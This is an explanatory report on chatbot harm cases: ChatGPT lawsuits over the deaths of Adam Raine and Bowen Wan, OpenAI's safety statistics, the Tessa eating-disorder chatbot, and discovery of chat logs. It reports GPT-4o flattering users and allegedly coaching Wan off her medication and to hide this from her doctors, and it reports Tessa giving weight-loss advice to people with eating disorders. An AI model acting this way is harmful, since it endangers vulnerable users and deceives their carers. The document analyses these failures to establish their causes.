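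Adam Raine died before the update came out, so it can't explain his conversations. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026), a profile on the website of the Raines' law firm, still mentions the update's withdrawal alongside his death.

Two details in the posts could still matter to the case brought by Raine's parents. OpenAI wrote in May that it had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", which suggests that it knew of the risk before the update. The April post described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how OpenAI taught its models, but the May post described the signal based on those ratings as an addition. If such ratings had also shaped earlier versions, which only the training records can show, a milder form of the same fault could have affected Raine's conversations.

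### From a general admission to one conversation

In another post that summer, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". On 26 August 2025, the company made its better-known admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Quartz's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT protections as it's hit with lawsuit* reported that the Raines sued the same day. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) reported that OpenAI also gave the admission to The New York Times in response to the suit.

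OpenAI's admission of a technical weakness was more damaging than silence, but less damaging than the Raines' later allegation that the company had deliberately removed its safeguards. A company accused of intent may prefer to admit a technical weakness. That is a reason not to treat the admission as the whole explanation, though it doesn't make the admission false.

In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged the problem but did not explain its cause. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a chat, but the text it reads before each reply changes. Many earlier agreeable replies might make another one more likely, or early warnings might drop out of the text the model reads.

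To apply the admission to the man in the composite case, an investigator would have to establish four things:

1. The weakness existed in the version he used. OpenAI did not name the affected versions or say when it discovered the problem.
2. His conversation was long enough. If he opened a new chat each night for two months, he had about sixty short conversations, and the system's memory might matter more than length. OpenAI said it was still researching how to make safeguards work across separate chats.
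3. The replies got worse as the conversation grew, which a full transcript could show.
4. The length made them worse. His own messages might instead have become harder to interpret. Engineers could test this by giving the model his last message in a fresh chat.

Suppose the investigator gives these steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, each assuming that the earlier steps are true. Multiplying them gives a 30% chance that the admitted weakness explains the reply. The admission mainly affects the first number. If the investigator would have set that number at 0.5 without the admission, the result would have been 17%. The admission nearly doubles the probability, but the explanation is still more likely wrong than right. The investigator has to get the other three numbers from the man's own records.

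In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The post shows that OpenAI had a working system for human review by August 2025, which supports the Raines' argument that it could have used one for self-harm. The post does not show whether the system existed when Raine was alive, or whether a reviewer would have helped him.

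### How OpenAI graded its October figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, contains the company's most widely quoted statistics. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this figure includes implicit signs, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in method can greatly alter estimates of such rare events.

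These figures measure how many people might be affected by poor replies, but not how many receive one. On the frequency of poor replies, OpenAI reported an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that did not fully comply with its desired behaviour on suicide and self-harm. It defined that behaviour in its own guides, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside clinicians review them.

It also reported several test results, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, includes more. The size of the improvement depends on the test conversations, the grader and the older model used for comparison.

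| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Who or what graded the replies | Older model | Result | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | Not stated | GPT-5, August version | Only the change published | 65% |
| Difficult conversations, sample of 630 | Clinicians | GPT-4o | Only the change published | 52% |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Automated grader | GPT-5, August version | 77% to 91% compliant | 61% |
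| Test set on self-harm intent | Language model checking for disallowed content | GPT-5, August version | 87.4% to 93.3% passed | 47% |
| Test set on self-harm instructions | Language model checking for disallowed content | GPT-5, August version | 80.5% to 89.0% passed | 44% |

The falls in the last three rows can be calculated from the published scores. For example, failures in the third row dropped from 23% to 9%. OpenAI did not publish the failure rates for the first two rows, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. A family would need the actual rates to judge whether a bad reply was a rare accident.

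Graders checking for disallowed content can also pass a reply that does nothing to help. In the composite case, the chatbot called the man generous and did not ask what he meant. A grader looking for encouragement or instructions might find neither, but a clinician would probably fail the reply because it ignored a sign of danger.

OpenAI built the addendum's test sets around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, and said that error rates on these sets do not represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate the benefit of a new model. Suppose models A and B each fail in 10% of conversations, and their failures are independent. On a test made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, and its estimate from real traffic would not have the same problem.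 But that estimate combines the effects of the new model and other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time, so it can't show how much the model itself improved.

The clinicians' ratings have the advantage of human judgment, but the same network of clinicians also wrote model replies and advised OpenAI on its approach. OpenAI did not say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply. The raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so they disagreed about many of the replies that OpenAI was counting as successes or failures. If they called half of the replies desirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% agreement, the middle of the reported range, would give a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.48. If they called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.19.

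OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where it had admitted a weakness two months earlier. It did not say whether this meant 95% of replies or of conversations. If it meant replies, and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 risky messages would have a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users asked for instructions, which the man in the composite case never did.

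### The "older version" reply

A year later OpenAI cited the improvement in its models when responding to a lawsuit. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died on 12 February 2026. A medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued on 27 October, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o advised her to stop taking her medication without consulting her doctors and encouraged her to hide this from them.

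The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). She raised concerns about reducing the drug at least 158 times in those messages. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors but usually did not, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

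OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that newer versions were better at recognising when someone might need urgent attention. The company had made a similar statement about a student's overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. It had not yet filed an answer in the Wan case when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

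The first half of Pusateri's reply appears to be true, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but the removal doesn't show what caused the chatbot's replies. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company withdrew several other models on the same day, including two versions of GPT-5, and retired the GPT-5.1 models less than a month later. A family that sues eight months after a death will often be suing over a withdrawn model, whether the fault lay in its training, memory or system prompt, or there was no fault.

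OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal of GPT-4o on 29 January, before Wan died, so it was not a response to her death, although it took effect one day after. The company's stated reason was low use, with only 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn the model once, in August 2025, and restored it after some paying subscribers objected.

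That history makes the second half of the reply risky for OpenAI. If newer models were better, the company already had a safer alternative while Wan was using GPT-4o. Her family bases this argument on the October 2025 figures, according to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*. By their account, one cause of the failure would be OpenAI's decision to keep offering the older model. But OpenAI's October comparisons with GPT-4o covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. A model could improve in all those areas and still give dangerous advice about prescription drugs.

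It is also unclear whether one model wrote all the replies Wan received. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of a safety router that could switch models for a single message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If the router was active in Wan's account, a newer model may have written some of the replies that her parents attribute to GPT-4o. Both the family's account and OpenAI's would then need correcting, and the deployment record could show by how much.

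### Later fixes and admissions in court

A later fix is weak evidence that the earlier product was faulty, though plaintiffs often cite it as proof. Companies also improve sound products. Suppose 95% of companies would add a safeguard after a death if their product had been defective, and 80% would do so if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the fix barely changes the odds of a defect. With ChatGPT the ratio may be even closer to 1, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an update would have followed almost any death within a few months.

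A fix may also address a different fault from the one that caused the harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways for ChatGPT to contact someone a user had chosen, and in May 2026 it began introducing the feature (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Anyone can confirm that the feature exists, but its introduction doesn't show why ChatGPT gave a particular bad reply in 2025, or that warning the contact would have prevented a death. Similarly, Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chats for users under 18 removed those users from the risk without identifying what had gone wrong in any one conversation.

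In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning (Justia, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*). The committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), that a later fix is "equally consistent with injury by mere accident". In the terms used here, that is a likelihood ratio of 1. The committee also wanted to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

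If a company claims that a safeguard was impossible, the rule lets the plaintiff use the safeguard's later introduction to show that it was feasible. The rule also does not cover measures taken before the injury, as North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains in its account of a 1997 amendment. In the Wan case, the October 2025 improvements came before her death and would fall outside the federal rule, and the removal of GPT-4o came a day after her death.

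OpenAI rolled back the update in April 2025, 17 days after Adam Raine died, probably without knowing of his death. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines whether courts should exclude evidence of fixes made by defendants who did not know about the injury. The worry about discouraging safety measures is weaker in such cases, because a company can't hold back a fix for fear of a lawsuit it doesn't expect.

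Most of the ChatGPT cases are in California's state courts, where the rule is narrower. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars using later fixes to prove negligence or culpable conduct, but does not mention defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle blamed its aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear about the switch, holding that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, under which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. It also doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just so that an improvement couldn't be used against it.

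The Raines and the Wans could therefore use OpenAI's later changes to support a strict liability claim but not to prove negligence. A judge would have to tell the jury to consider the same fix for one claim and ignore it for the other. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg is suing in federal court, where Rule 407 also bars using such changes to prove a product defect. Even when jurors can hear about a later fix under *Ault*, they can still decide that it proves very little.

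The hearsay rule usually prevents a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true, but it allows a party to use an opponent's own statements, even if they weren't damaging when the opponent made them. A family suing OpenAI could therefore offer the company's sentence about long conversations as evidence against it, and OpenAI could then explain or dispute the sentence. But to use its own October statistics as proof that ChatGPT had improved, OpenAI would normally need a witness who could explain the measurements and answer questions about them.

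### What makes a company statement worth believing

Outsiders would know far less about these failures if OpenAI had published nothing, because only OpenAI had seen the reward signals, the test results and the objections from its expert testers. Willison (2025) compared the May 2025 post to a good "outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails. Lawyers can also use the post to identify records to request in discovery, including the testers' comments and the results of the trial with users. OpenAI also published some unfavourable results. The October addendum shows that the updated model gave false answers slightly more often on a test of factual questions, up from 49% to 52%.

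The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reported that the states also argue that new safeguards do not show ChatGPT is now safe enough. To respond, OpenAI may have to produce the measurements behind its public statements.

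The risk of being contradicted gives a company a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to be vague. Almost nothing in a transcript could disprove the statement that safety training "may degrade". But OpenAI's admission that it released an update despite its testers' doubts concerns a particular week. Former employees and internal messages could contradict it, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by inventing it.

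## The Tessa chatbot: who changed it, and what the record shows

OpenAI both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it holds most of the technical records in the cases so far. With Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, the work was split among three organisations. University researchers wrote the programme, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered it on its website, and the company Cass, formerly X2AI, ran the software. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who had told it about an eating disorder. The three have given different accounts of how that happened, and the records that could be used to check those accounts are still private.

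### A scripted programme and its trial

The researchers started with Student Bodies, their online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It worked better with human moderators, but hiring enough of them to reach large numbers of people cost too much. A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, received NEDA funding in 2018 and turned the course into a chatbot, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* The new version, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, media images and healthy eating. It was rule-based, meaning people wrote the replies in advance and rules determined which one the chatbot sent.

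The team then ran a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list, and followed them for six months. The groups had 352 and 348 women, according to the medical news site MDedge.

Concern about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, which is usually considered a small effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms also fell further at three months, but not at six. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. At six months, the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group. For example, if 85% of the waiting-list group had stayed free of one, about 92% of the chatbot group would have.

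Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, cautioned that a waiting list is a weak comparison. The trial can show that Tessa was better than nothing, but not that it was better than another programme.

### Unsuitable replies before the upgrade

Tessa gave some bad replies even when people had written all its replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) covers 52,129 messages that 2,409 people sent Tessa between September 2019 and May 2020. Seven of the researchers divided up the transcripts each month and looked for replies that seemed wrong.

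Tessa asked one user for a few things that made them feel good about themselves. The user listed things they hated, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When asked for a small healthy eating goal, another user proposed not eating, and Tessa praised the hard work. The researchers replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but acknowledged that the new reply still did not address the danger. This is a clear capability limit, because the rules could not recognise what the user meant.

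A harmful reply from Tessa is therefore not enough to show that somebody had added generative AI, meaning software that composes new text.

The study also shows that parts of Tessa lay outside the researchers' script. X2AI's wider platform supplied a crisis module, a module for swearing, and a function for recognising and answering questions. Keywords or a question mark could trigger the question function. A company algorithm also sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure. When one user wrote of "hurting myself" with negative talk about their body, the crisis module asked about suicidal thoughts and then trapped the user in a loop. The researchers kept the crisis module but switched off the platform's responses to trigger words irrelevant to Body Positive. Chan and colleagues called the result a "hybrid model".

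Some of the researchers' own changes caused new faults. For example, after they introduced a system-wide reminder in January 2020, users had trouble unsubscribing. The researchers recommended recording every change and continuing to review transcripts after a programme was finished.

### From release to withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. In October it passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity. Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones, which she saw as diet culture. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the wording soon disappeared. Cass says that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer early in 2023. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident Cass meant.

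On 31 March 2023 NEDA told its telephone helpline staff that it would wind the service down and move to Tessa, according to the timeline in *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025). NEDA later denied that Tessa was a replacement. News coverage in late May led many people to try the chatbot, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Maxwell asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned healthy eating habits, and when she asked for details it gave her targets for eating less and losing weight. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and got similar advice.

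Maxwell posted about her conversation on 29 May, and NEDA withdrew Tessa the next day. Doctors told the Wall Street Journal that the rate of weight loss Tessa suggested could be safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but was wrong for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. The dispute since then has mostly been about what caused the failure. As for injury, a New York Times article reposted on a blog, *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023), reports that Joanna Kandel, who runs another eating disorder charity, said her charity's helpline had taken calls from people who were very upset by Tessa.

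NEDA's first explanations did not last. A vice president of the charity called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then saw the screenshots, apologised and deleted her comments, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. NEDA said someone had hacked the chatbot, in a statement printed in Cheddar News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*. Thompson blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa" in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). But Maxwell's opening question was not a trick, and a person with an eating disorder might well ask about losing weight.

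Thompson also said that Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged with Tessa over the holiday weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is 0.1%, but the 25,000 appear to include users' own messages and exchanges unrelated to food. If 500 of them were answers to questions about food or weight, the failure rate for those answers would be 5%. A few long conversations like Maxwell's, which lasted 35 minutes, could account for most of the 25. Outsiders could not check the count without the messages. Gizmodo reported that Maxwell also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many people had received such advice. At the pace of the earlier transcript reviews, one person with access could have read all the weekend's messages in about 13 hours.

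### Three accounts of one change

Cass explained the change in stages. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that Thompson first quoted Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, as saying the company was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. When the Wall Street Journal asked whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, Rauws said only that some of its chatbots had generative features. A week later, in the Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), he said Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. WYSU reported that he called it a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature", which could write new replies.

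| Question | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Tessa write new replies? | NEDA believed that it could not. | Yes, after an upgrade in 2022. | The version they built and tested could not. |
| Who agreed to the change? | Nobody told NEDA, and it would have refused. | The change was part of NEDA's contract. | Fitzsimmons-Craft was not involved in Tessa's later development. |
| Where did the snack message come from? | NEDA has given no clear public answer. | It was scripted, not generated. | Their team did not write it. |
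| What went wrong in May 2023? | Hackers or bad actors, then content added without its knowledge. | The new feature broke its guidelines about 0.1% of the time. | Probably AI-generated text, from a bug or a feature that someone turned on. |

Most of these accounts can be true at once. The researchers could have tested a chatbot that couldn't leave its script, and Cass could have changed it afterwards. The contract might have allowed upgrades without requiring Cass to announce them, in which case NEDA could honestly say that it never knew. The observational study suggests how this might have happened. The question function belonged to Cass's platform, so the company could have upgraded it for all its chatbots without changing the Body Positive script, and anyone who checked the script would have seen no difference.

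NEDA's early statements also support its claim that it did not know about the generative feature. In the days before the withdrawal, its staff told reporters that Tessa could not go off script. If NEDA had known about the feature, it would have been foolish to risk saying this while thousands of people were trying the chatbot. But not knowing does not clear NEDA of responsibility, because it could have asked its vendor what had changed, and the October complaint gave it a reason to ask.

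The accounts conflict more directly over what the two organisations agreed. Thompson said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", while Rauws said the feature fell within the contract. One may have been referring to an understanding and the other to a written clause. NEDA did not pay for the service, so the terms may also have been less detailed than in a paid contract, though neither side has said so.

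### What the screenshots can tell apart

Generated text should answer the user's question and pick up details from earlier messages. Some of Maxwell's screenshots fit this. When she mentioned a measuring device she had used during her illness, Tessa suggested where to buy one. A script could do that only if its writer had expected the remark. Rauws also said that AI-generated answers carried disclaimers, and that the weight-loss advice told users to consult a healthcare provider. But Maxwell and Conason received the same phrase about "healthy and sustainable" weight loss, as we would expect from a script. A language model can also repeat stock phrases, so the repetition is only weak evidence against generated text.

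A scripted reply matched to the wrong message would probably be irrelevant, and other users would have received the same words. One of Maxwell's exchanges looks like such a mismatch. She asked whether Tessa's tips would help her lose weight, and the chatbot answered with a description of Body Positive, according to Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023). A single conversation may therefore contain both scripted and generated replies, and an investigator would have to find the cause of each one separately.

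Scripted content that is unsuited to people who are already ill would be harder to spot, because it would be fluent, relevant and sensible for a healthy reader. The snack message fits that description, and it could have come from elsewhere on Cass's platform. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) describes a scripted module of 27 messages on diet and depression in Tess, an earlier chatbot from the company. Of the 354 users in the study, 112 were sent to that module first, more than to any other. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* notes that a health system had also customised Tess to support weight management in adolescents. Nobody has shown that an older module became active in Tessa, but if one did, Cass could be right that the snack message was scripted, and the researchers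 could be right that they had not written it.

The fourth possible cause is a failure of change control, the process in which a vendor tells a deployer about a planned change and the deployer tests and approves it before users see it. It could have occurred alongside any of the other three, because it explains how a bad reply reached the public rather than how the software produced it. Screenshots can't show whether change control failed, because they would look the same if NEDA had approved the feature, overlooked an email about it or never heard of it.

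Generated text is the best-supported cause of the May advice, mainly because of what Cass has admitted. In an email to The New York Times, Rauws wrote that "this feature did not stick to guidelines" 0.1% of the time. Cass could have blamed the researchers' script instead. Fitzsimmons-Craft reached a similar conclusion after reviewing Maxwell's conversation, according to Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. But she inferred this from the text of the conversation, and she had a reason to prefer an explanation that cleared her script.

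Unlike Maxwell, reporters who tried Tessa shortly before the withdrawal got no reply. Tessa did not answer when Gizmodo typed "I hate my body", and Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023) also reports getting no reply. Those messages were statements, whereas Maxwell asked questions, so perhaps only questions reached the new feature. However, WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports that Tessa did not reply when asked what the programme was. Heavy traffic or a different version of the software could also explain the lack of replies.

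Even if the feature wrote the advice, the cause of the failure would remain partly unknown. Cass has not publicly said which model it used, what instructions the model received, or whether those instructions mentioned eating disorders. Rauws said its data came only from authoritative sources. An ordinary medical source may recommend gradual weight loss, so a model could have followed its sources accurately and still given dangerous advice to Tessa's users. The fault would then lie in the instructions or the choice of sources rather than in the model's ability.

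### The records that would settle it

Four records would answer most of these questions:

- The contract between NEDA and Cass would show whether Cass could add a generative feature, and whether it had to give notice or get approval.
- The change log would show when Cass turned the feature on, whether that was before the October 2022 complaint, and which older modules were active.
- A record of the version live on 29 May would show which model, instructions and sources were behind Maxwell's replies.
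- A tag on each reply, marking it as scripted or generated, would separate generated text from the two scripted causes.

The tag would be the easiest to keep, since the software already has to choose a route for each reply. For a scripted reply, the tag could also include the module's name, which would show whether the snack message came from Body Positive.

None of the four appears to be public. Rauws told NPR that privacy rules prevented him from describing the early 2023 incident without the user's permission. That is a fair reason to withhold a conversation, but it does not apply to a contract or a list of software changes.

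NEDA promised "a complete investigation" in May 2023. Thompson later told Scripps News that NEDA had found an underlying issue, but did not say what it was. There are no known published findings, and no known later account in which NEDA, Cass or the researchers resolve their differences.

Later papers have not added independent evidence about the cause, however many of them repeat the same explanation. *Private Yet Social* (2024) uses Tessa as an example of the risks of chatbots built on large language models, though no public record identifies the model. *Preventing Another Tessa* bases its timeline on press reports from 2023.

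### Why the trial no longer applied

The researchers had tested only the scripted Tessa. Once Cass allowed Tessa to write new replies, visitors to NEDA's website received a treatment that the women in the trial had not. The trial result still applied to the scripted version, but it could not show whether the new replies were safe or whether Tessa still had the same benefits.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, make this point about software upgrades in general. They also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of messages. That description is fair, but choosing among prewritten replies is different from composing new ones. They cite the reply about "great qualities" as evidence, although Chan and colleagues list the tone algorithm among the remedies for that reply.

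Tessa's audience had also changed since the trial, which enrolled women at risk of an eating disorder and excluded those who already had one. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as those at high risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that NEDA did not offer it to people with a disorder, but when Conason told Tessa she had one, the conversation continued. Even if the script had stayed the same, the trial would not have shown that Tessa was safe for people with an eating disorder.

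The trial was also too small to find rare failures. Even if none of the 352 women in the chatbot group had received a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on the share of users who would receive one would have been about 0.85% (3/352). At that rate, about 45 of the 5,289 people who NEDA said had used Tessa could have received one.

NEDA kept citing the research after the upgrade. In May 2023 a spokesperson told Vice that 700 women had tested Tessa from November 2021 through 2023, and that 375 had rated it 100% helpful. Those figures do not match the published trial, which came out in December 2021 after six months of follow-up and had only 352 women in its chatbot group.

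With change control, Cass would have described the upgrade to NEDA and the researchers before turning it on. They could then have run the stored messages from 2019 and 2020, with names removed, through the new version and looked for replies that were not in the script. Those messages included questions about when and how much to eat, so the test would probably have revealed that Tessa could now generate its own answers. NEDA could then have refused the feature or asked for a new trial.

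The researchers have since planned a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, described in TrialX's *Adolescent Chatbot*. The website Syfrah lists what appears to be the same trial, led by Fitzsimmons-Craft, as recruiting. The trial again excludes anyone who already has an eating disorder.

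## What discovery can compel and what it leaves out

Outsiders who want to see the change log for Tessa can only ask Cass for it. People who sue a company have more power, because a judge can order it to hand over internal records and make its employees answer questions under oath.

Lawyers mainly use three tools. A document request obliges the other side to search for and hand over existing records, such as emails, test results and source code. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. The witness can be a particular employee or someone the company chooses to speak for it on a subject, such as how it set its safety thresholds. Expert inspection lets a specialist examine something the company won't copy, such as source code on a secure computer or, if the judge agrees, the model itself. A company can object that a request is irrelevant, too burdensome or covered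 by legal privilege, and the judge settles disputes the two sides can't.

### The records that would separate the causes

Six kinds of internal record would help most with the failure cause.

| Record | Cause it could support | Cause it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Launch reviews | A decision to release the model despite a known fault | An unforeseen fault, if a reviewer described the problem before launch |
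| Safety test results | A capability limit, if the model missed indirect warnings however testers worded the prompt | Weakening over long conversations, if the model failed just as often in its first replies |
| Reward and preference data (the scores that steered training) | Training that favoured agreeable replies | The same cause, if candid replies regularly earned higher scores |
| Comparisons between model versions | A fault introduced by one update | The same cause, if the previous version failed as often |
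| System prompt history | A changed or missing instruction | A change of instructions, if the text stayed the same while the replies got worse |
| Rules that act on classifier flags | A threshold set too high, or a high score that triggered nothing | A faulty classifier, if it scored the dangerous messages correctly |

In the Raine case, the training data and the system prompt history could show whether OpenAI had applied its February 2025 rules to the model before Adam Raine died in April. If it had, lawyers would still need the comparisons between versions to see whether the rules made the model's replies worse.

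Launch reviews are more useful for showing what the company knew than for showing what caused a particular reply. An email warning that a model flatters people would help a family seeking punitive damages, but that tendency might have had nothing to do with the reply at issue in their case.

### How the New York plaintiffs got the chat logs

A copyright dispute in New York is a detailed public example of discovery against a chatbot company. The New York Times, other news organisations and a group of authors accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission to train its models. The federal court combined 16 such lawsuits (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT copies their articles. Such copying is rare, as are dangerous replies about suicide, and only OpenAI had the conversations needed to measure it.

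The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to preserve chat logs as evidence. In January 2025 the news organisations raised the company's deletion of some logs with the court. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said that it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

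That duty lasted four and a half months. On 9 October the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, with an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from a short list of accounts.

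These dates could affect what evidence a family has. If the man in the composite case had deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to keep it, but the order would probably not have preserved a chat he deleted in February or November of that year. A company must also keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it may not hear of a death until the family's lawyer writes to it.

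The second dispute was about how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. When the news organisations asked in May 2024 for logs related to their content, OpenAI said it couldn't readily search for them. In a later court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentioned The New York Times.

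Both sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose the conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied.

In October the news organisations demanded the whole sample of chats. OpenAI said it had never agreed to that, and offered only the chats that matched search terms or shared a string of words with the plaintiffs' works. It proposed using classifiers to describe the rest. OpenAI pointed out that, by the news organisations' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant.

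Wang rejected the offer. Wang's *Order* of 7 November cited a California case in which the AI company Anthropic had to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample. In December Wang refused to reconsider, and held that even chats without copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, depended partly on what else people did with ChatGPT.

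On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld two orders, one for the news organisations and one for the authors, requiring OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. He wrote that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy. He thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected it well enough, Lee reports.

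OpenAI's offer would have worked badly in a case about suicide. The man in the composite case wrote that his family would have an easier time once he was gone. A search for words such as "suicide" would not find that message, and a classifier might miss it too. If the classifier is one of the suspected causes of the harm, using it to choose the evidence would leave out the messages it failed to catch.

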